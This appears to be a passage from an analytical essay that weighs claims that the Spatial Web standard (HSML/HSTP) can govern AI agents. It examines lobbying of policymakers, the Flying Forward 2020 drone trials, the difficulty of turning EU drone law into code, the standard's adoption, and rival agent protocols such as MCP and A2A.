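An outside check does not depend on how the agent thinks. A payment system can verify a credential from a language model, an active-inference agent or a person. People in the project have made similar claims. In the first webinar, George Percivall, vice-chair of the IEEE working group, described the standard as enabling an ecosystem in which "AIs, like ChatGPT" do what people think they should. VERSES told investors in 2023 that its product Genius could work with current AI systems and provide "security and steering". In April 2025, Holt (2025) argued that the protocols today's AI agents use could not survive without the Spatial Web, which implies that those agents could use it.

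Holt still maintains that the two belong together. In the podcast episode *Human-Agent Team of Teams*, McGrath and Rivera (2025) asked her about the shift from language models to active inference. She replied that AI has to spread across networks, run on local devices, and share knowledge in a way that is "safe and trustworthy and fair". She said this requires AI to mimic human intelligence, and "we're not going to get that from current AI". Adaptability and local operation may be good reasons to prefer active inference for some jobs. But Holt did not explain why fairness or safety would require it, and the humans whose intelligence she wants AI to mimic also break laws.

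Active inference does not by itself make an agent obey the law either, because a developer has to specify or train the agent's preferences. A delivery drone with a strong preference for arriving on time and a weak one for avoiding restricted airspace could fly through that airspace. If the developer has written the preferences out explicitly, active inference could make the conflict easier to find, but somebody would still have to set them correctly.

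### Who took the case to policymakers

Holt's part in the campaign was public advocacy. She wrote the HackerNoon article and read it on her podcast. The closest she came to an institutional audience seems to have been an August 2024 interview that a library network hosted in association with the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (listed in Audible's *The Spatial Web*, 2024). Her AIX Global Innovations biography lists keynotes and annual symposium talks but no testimony or government briefings, and no public record of a briefing or letter to policymakers has emerged.

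Other people approached policymakers directly. VERSES aimed its two webinars, "A New Pathway for Policymakers", at them, with René, Sayegh, Percivall and Stockburger as the named speakers. Sayegh also presented the case in Geneva at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, with slides dated 24 August 2023. Much of that presentation was about VERSES's products. Some of the early press coverage was promotional too. The Deep Dive's *Verses Proposes Regulatory Path For AI In New Report* carries a disclosure that VERSES sponsored it.

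In its 2023 investor update, VERSES said that the report was "being promoted" in the US Senate, Congress and the Georgia legislature, and counted influence on governments among its achievements. But in the release that accompanied the report, VERSES warned investors that policymakers might not use it at all. In its 2024 vision document, the European computing research network HiPEAC included a chapter on the Spatial Web and called for new socio-technical standards. The document is a research roadmap and does not commit any government to the idea.

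Georgia is the best test of whether the case persuaded lawmakers, because Stockburger presented it to two state senate committees there on 1 November 2023. He told them that governments would "control the keys to the network" and admit AI on the basis of standards. John Albers, who chaired one of the committees, said he wanted guardrails that did not stifle innovation and hoped to have a governance framework within six months.

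Albers then led a study committee on AI, which held eight meetings in 2024. The Georgia Senate's *Final Report of the Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists speakers from universities, Amazon, IBM and the Heritage Foundation, among others, but nobody from VERSES, Dentons or the Spatial Web Foundation. CGI, a consulting firm that had also testified in 2023, received a seat on the committee. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, counts 22 recommendations from the committee. They include a data privacy law, a state AI board, and an AI policy for every agency, city and school system, with rules on when people should intervene and how they can override a decision. On deepfakes, Axios' *Georgia lawmakers want to hold deepfake AI developers accountable* (2024) reports that the lawmakers favoured holding developers accountable for their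 systems, the approach Holt had hoped to replace.

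## What the drone trials and later adoption show

Holt's main evidence is Flying Forward 2020, an EU-funded research project on drones in cities. She says that VERSES led the project and that drones obeyed rules translated into HSML without human intervention. The project did fly autonomous drones, and its researchers tried to put drone law into a form computers could use, but its records support a more modest claim than Holt's.

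### Who ran the trials

Brainport Development, the Eindhoven region's economic development agency, coordinated the project. The Estonian Research Council (ETAG) entry for the project, *Creating the 21st century spatial ecosystem*, lists VERSES as one of eleven other participants. Brainport was already leading the bid in May 2020, according to ESMARTCITY (2020), a Spanish news site on smart cities. The budget was €6,090,825, and ESMARTCITY (2023) reports that the EU paid all but about €91,000 of it.

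VERSES did supply an important part of the project, COSM (later spelled KOSM), the software that was supposed to govern how the drones behaved. High Tech Campus Eindhoven's *HTCE Successfully Completes Demonstrations for the FF2020 Project* (2022) calls the company a "technical partner". Holt may have had this work in mind when she wrote that VERSES led the project.

The partners planned ten demonstrations at five sites, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europe's Flying Forward research project announces 10 live demonstrations*. The sites were a business campus in Eindhoven, a hospital in Milan, a science park in Tartu, the University of Oulu and the city of Zaragoza. CORDIS's *Creating the 21st century spatial ecosystem*, the closing summary in the European Commission's research database, confirms that tests took place at five sites but does not give the number of flights.

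### What the drones did and what people did

The first drone trials ran in Eindhoven from March to September 2022. Drones inspected buildings, patrolled the campus and delivered meals, packages and defibrillators. Some flew beyond the visual line of sight, meaning no pilot was watching them directly. In the security trial, a campus sensor could alert the system, which sent a drone to the spot and passed pictures to the guards.

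People still decided where the drones could go. Innovation Origins' *The High Tech Campus showcases simultaneous and autonomous drone operations* reports that before a mission could start, a planner had to outline the flying area, mark any no-fly zones and map the route. At the end of a delivery, the drone found its landing place by scanning a QR code on the ground. The drones flew without anyone steering them, which is one fair meaning of "without human intervention". The article does not describe drones reading the law and working out a lawful route, which would be a much greater achievement.

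In October 2022 the trials moved to Zaragoza, where drones monitored the crowds at the city's largest festival. VERSES's video description, *Flying Forward 2020 Autonomous Drone Demonstration in Zaragoza, Spain*, reports a crowd of over 350,000 and says the flight conformed to EU regulations, but does not explain how compliance was checked.

The second Zaragoza test, in March 2023, was a search exercise in a closed-off part of a park. Two drones sent live pictures by satellite to LabelFuse, a Dutch company whose software looked for people and objects. Unmanned Airspace's *Zaragoza City to conduct second round of drone testing for Flying* (2023), published before the test, said that KOSM would ensure "strict compliance with air traffic regulations and data privacy laws". According to the same article, the software would use facial recognition, so the organisers chose two members of the fire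 department as the people to be found and planned to place them among volunteers. The organisers had therefore settled the hardest privacy question before take-off, whatever KOSM did during the flight.

The trials also ran into practical problems. The first Zaragoza flights showed that the drones needed a more dependable connection to the command post, so the fire service brought a portable antenna to the second test. In Eindhoven, the campus found "shortcomings and obstacles" in several parts of its drone operations, according to Unmanned Airspace's *HTCE shares lessons learned during Flying Forward 2020 living lab demonstrations*. Such problems are normal in research, and the trials were partly meant to find them.

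The important number for Holt's claim is how often the software stopped a drone that was about to break a rule. The closing summary in CORDIS doesn't give that number or a compliance rate, and it doesn't mention HSML or VERSES. CORDIS also lists a separate evaluation report, which was meant to assess the demonstrations against the applicable regulations. Without a count of prevented violations, a lawful flight is weak evidence for the software, because the planners may have kept the drone away from every place where it could break the law.

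### How much drone law became code

The project's legal work began with finding the relevant law, which is hard because EU rules on drones refer to many other rules. Legal experts made an overview with the help of a method that van Dijck, On, Snel and colleagues (2023) describe in *Retrieving Relevant EU Drone Legislation with Citation Analysis*. The method finds relevant laws by following the references from one EU law to another.

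Researchers then converted individual sentences into machine-readable instructions and organised them in an ontology, a formal map of concepts and how they relate. They used this to build a database that drone operators could query about risk assessments and municipalities could use to get what CORDIS calls "a minimum level of understanding of the rules". The database is a useful reference tool, but it only has to give a person an answer to act on, not control a drone.

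A further step was to make the rules executable, so that software could apply them directly. Halfway through, the project promised to do this "as far as possible", according to CORDIS. By the end, researchers had developed and tested methods for extracting information from rules "in order to try" to express them in executable form. The closing summary does not list which rules reached that form. It describes the project's main software, a toolbox for cities, as a working proof of concept.

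One of the project's own papers shows how difficult the extraction was. Minkova, Chakravarthy and van Dijck (2023), in *Low-Resource Deontic Modality Classification in EU Legislation*, tested whether software could sort sentences from EU regulations into obligations, permissions, prohibitions, rights and powers. Sorting them correctly is a basic requirement, because a program that confuses a permission with a prohibition would be dangerous in a drone.

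Three law students labelled 200 randomly chosen provisions. A language model trained on legal texts then reached 90% accuracy, but 141 of the 193 test sentences were obligations, so a program that always answered "obligation" would have scored 73%. The model failed to recognise any of the six prohibitions, four rights or two powers. A second model did better across the categories but was still far from good enough to run unsupervised.

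The models were small and had little training data, with at most 20 examples of each rare category in the whole dataset. Today's language models would probably do much better, but they could not learn a right answer for sentences on which trained readers disagree. The students still disagreed about what some sentences meant after months of practice, and Minkova and colleagues considered the disagreement genuine enough to train a separate model on each student's answers.

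### "UA operators must fly safely"

The 2023 report that publicised the trials includes a rule that is hard to encode, "UA [unmanned aircraft] operators must fly safely". Most of it is straightforward, since the rule applies to operators, imposes a duty and concerns flying. Only the word "safely" is difficult. According to the report, HSML can mark the word as ambiguous and alert the lawmakers.

Legislators often choose a word like "safely" because they know that they cannot list every danger in advance. Suppose they instead required a drone to stay below 120 metres, keep 30 metres from bystanders and land if the wind exceeds 10 metres per second. A computer can check all three rules, but a drone could satisfy them with a cracked propeller or while flying towards a flock of birds. The lawmakers could add rules about propellers and birds, but then someone would think of another hazard.

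Fixed numerical limits can also be too strict. A drone carrying a defibrillator to a dying person might have good reason to pass 25 metres from a bystander. An exception for emergencies would help, but someone would have to define what counts as an emergency.

European aviation regulators deal with this partly by using a procedure instead of a definition. For many riskier flights, the operator prepares a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It scores the danger of meeting other aircraft and the danger to people on the ground, which depends on factors such as the drone's size and the number of people below. A table combines the scores into one of six levels, and a higher level requires stronger evidence that the operator can fly safely. Software can do the scoring, but an official still has to judge whether the evidence is good, for example whether a parachute test was realistic.

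HSML could record the result of that judgement as a credential, and a drone without the credential could be refused take-off. This would be worthwhile, but the aviation authority would still decide what "safely" means.

### Which rules translate well

Rules about zones, altitudes and licences are the best suited to being written as code. Each can be checked with a question that has a definite answer: whether a point lies inside a boundary, whether one number exceeds another, or whether a signature is valid. EU law already requires member states to publish their drone zones in a common digital format, so that drones and their operators can check them. This shows that the idea behind Holt's case works for such rules, and that governments can apply it without HSML.

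Research on legal texts finds a similar divide. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) describes a study in which eight law students, after more than ten rounds of training, worked in teams of two or three to mark the parts of 200 provisions from EU regulations. The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The students then learned where they had disagreed and could revise their answers.

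| What the students marked | Agreement at first | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| References to other laws | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Quantities | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Exceptions | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| The "then" part of if-then rules | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Prohibitions started even lower, at 0.49, but the students found so few that this figure is unreliable. The last row is more troubling, because each student marked around 900 such passages and reviewing the disputed ones did not help. An HSML rule has to state what follows when a condition is met, and the students often could not agree on which words in the law did this. Their task was also easier than a programmer's, because they only had to mark the text, while a programmer has to decide what it means in every case.

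Even a numerical rule can leave room for interpretation. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2016) gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed on an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. The programs differed greatly in the number and type of tickets they issued. A speed limit does not specify, for instance, whether five minutes above it count as one offence or many, so the programmer has to decide.

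Careful manual work can overcome some of these problems. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed Catala, a programming language for law that handles general rules and their exceptions in the order lawyers expect. They used it to encode French family benefits, with lawyers checking the code against the statute, and found a bug in the government's own program. Benefits law has many exceptions, but most depend on facts such as a child's age or a family's income, so the method would help much less with a term like "safely".

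### Adoption since approval

The drone trials ended more than a year before IEEE approved the standard in May 2025. They tested an earlier VERSES product, so even a complete success would not have shown that two independent companies could build compatible systems from the approved text.

No one has publicly run that test on the parts of the standard that matter most to governance. A conformance test compares a product with a specification that states exactly what the product should do. The foundation's early specifications would let a tester check whether a robot's identity document has the right fields, but not whether two companies' systems interpret a privacy rule in the same way.

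Much of what the sponsors have presented as progress consists of announcements: the successful ballot, the approval, and the claim that HSML and HSTP were now official standards. These are real steps in writing a standard, but they don't show that anyone is using it. Sales of VERSES's Genius, software for building agents that use active inference, would not be good evidence of adoption either, because a customer could use it inside one company without connecting anything to a Spatial Web. The same is true of Holt's Seed IQ.

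A stronger sign would be a public body relying on the system for a decision, such as an aviation authority accepting an HSML check instead of a paper application. No public example has emerged.

### Do other agent protocols need the Spatial Web?

While the Spatial Web standard was awaiting approval, technology companies were releasing their own ways to connect AI agents. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. In April 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers find each other and divide work. Holt argued that same month that the many agent protocols could not survive without the Spatial Web because they lacked a common framework, which it would provide.

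A customer's agent ordering a drone delivery could use A2A to find the delivery company's agent, which could use MCP to look up the weather. Neither protocol contains the rule on whether the drone may cross a school playground at noon. If every company finds and interprets such rules for itself, some will get them wrong, and the school will have no single place to post a change.

But the delivery company can get the rule it needs in other ways. For example, its agent could use MCP to read the government's existing map of drone zones. A shared map of which authority governs which place is the most distinctive part of the Spatial Web's design, and it would still be valuable, especially where several authorities overlap. However, it would be an additional service that agents could work without.

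Other standards already cover much of the rest. OAuth, a set of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. MCP uses it for authorisation. An extension published in 2023 allows very specific permissions, such as a single payment of a stated amount to a named shop. This is close to how an HSML contract would limit a robot to one corridor and one ten-minute period.

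The foundation already borrows identifier and credential formats from the W3C, which has also had the Open Digital Rights Language since 2018. This language expresses permissions, prohibitions and duties, and can limit them by time, place or purpose. It is mainly used to license content and data, and it does not describe physical activities in the way HSML is meant to. But it is already published and can express much of what a norm contains.

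Flanagan's survey showed many bodies working on the problem, so Holt's worry about fragmentation looks reasonable. Her prediction about survival has been less accurate. By December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which provide tools and data to agents, and none of them needed HSTP to work.

Some of the protocols have also begun to converge, as Holt expected, but with each other rather than on the Spatial Web standard. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund under the same foundation that December. Competing companies were willing to share a protocol once a neutral body held it and developers were already using it. The Spatial Web has a formal standard from a neutral body, but it has not shown comparable use.

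### An academic alternative

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues start from a concern much like Holt's. They argue that society needs shared systems outside the agents as well as agents that behave well, much as online shopping needed secure connections as well as honest shops. These systems would trace actions to the agents and people responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

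Some of their proposals resemble the Spatial Web's. Each agent would have an identifier, certificates could attest to its properties, and a link to a legal person would show whom to hold responsible. Other proposals address problems that the public descriptions of IEEE 2874 leave open. An "oversight layer" would let a person or another program step in while an agent was working and reject an action. A "rollback" would undo an action after the fact, as a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment. Rollbacks would be of little use after a hospital robot had knocked someone over, but they suit software agents that move money or change records.

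This proposal is even further from a finished system than Holt's, since it is a research agenda without a single standard. But it has the advantage that organisations can adopt its parts separately. A bank could add rollbacks for its own customers next month, and they would work even if no other bank did the same. The Spatial Web's central promise is that any machine could find and check the rules wherever it went, which requires a great many authorities to write their rules in the same language first.
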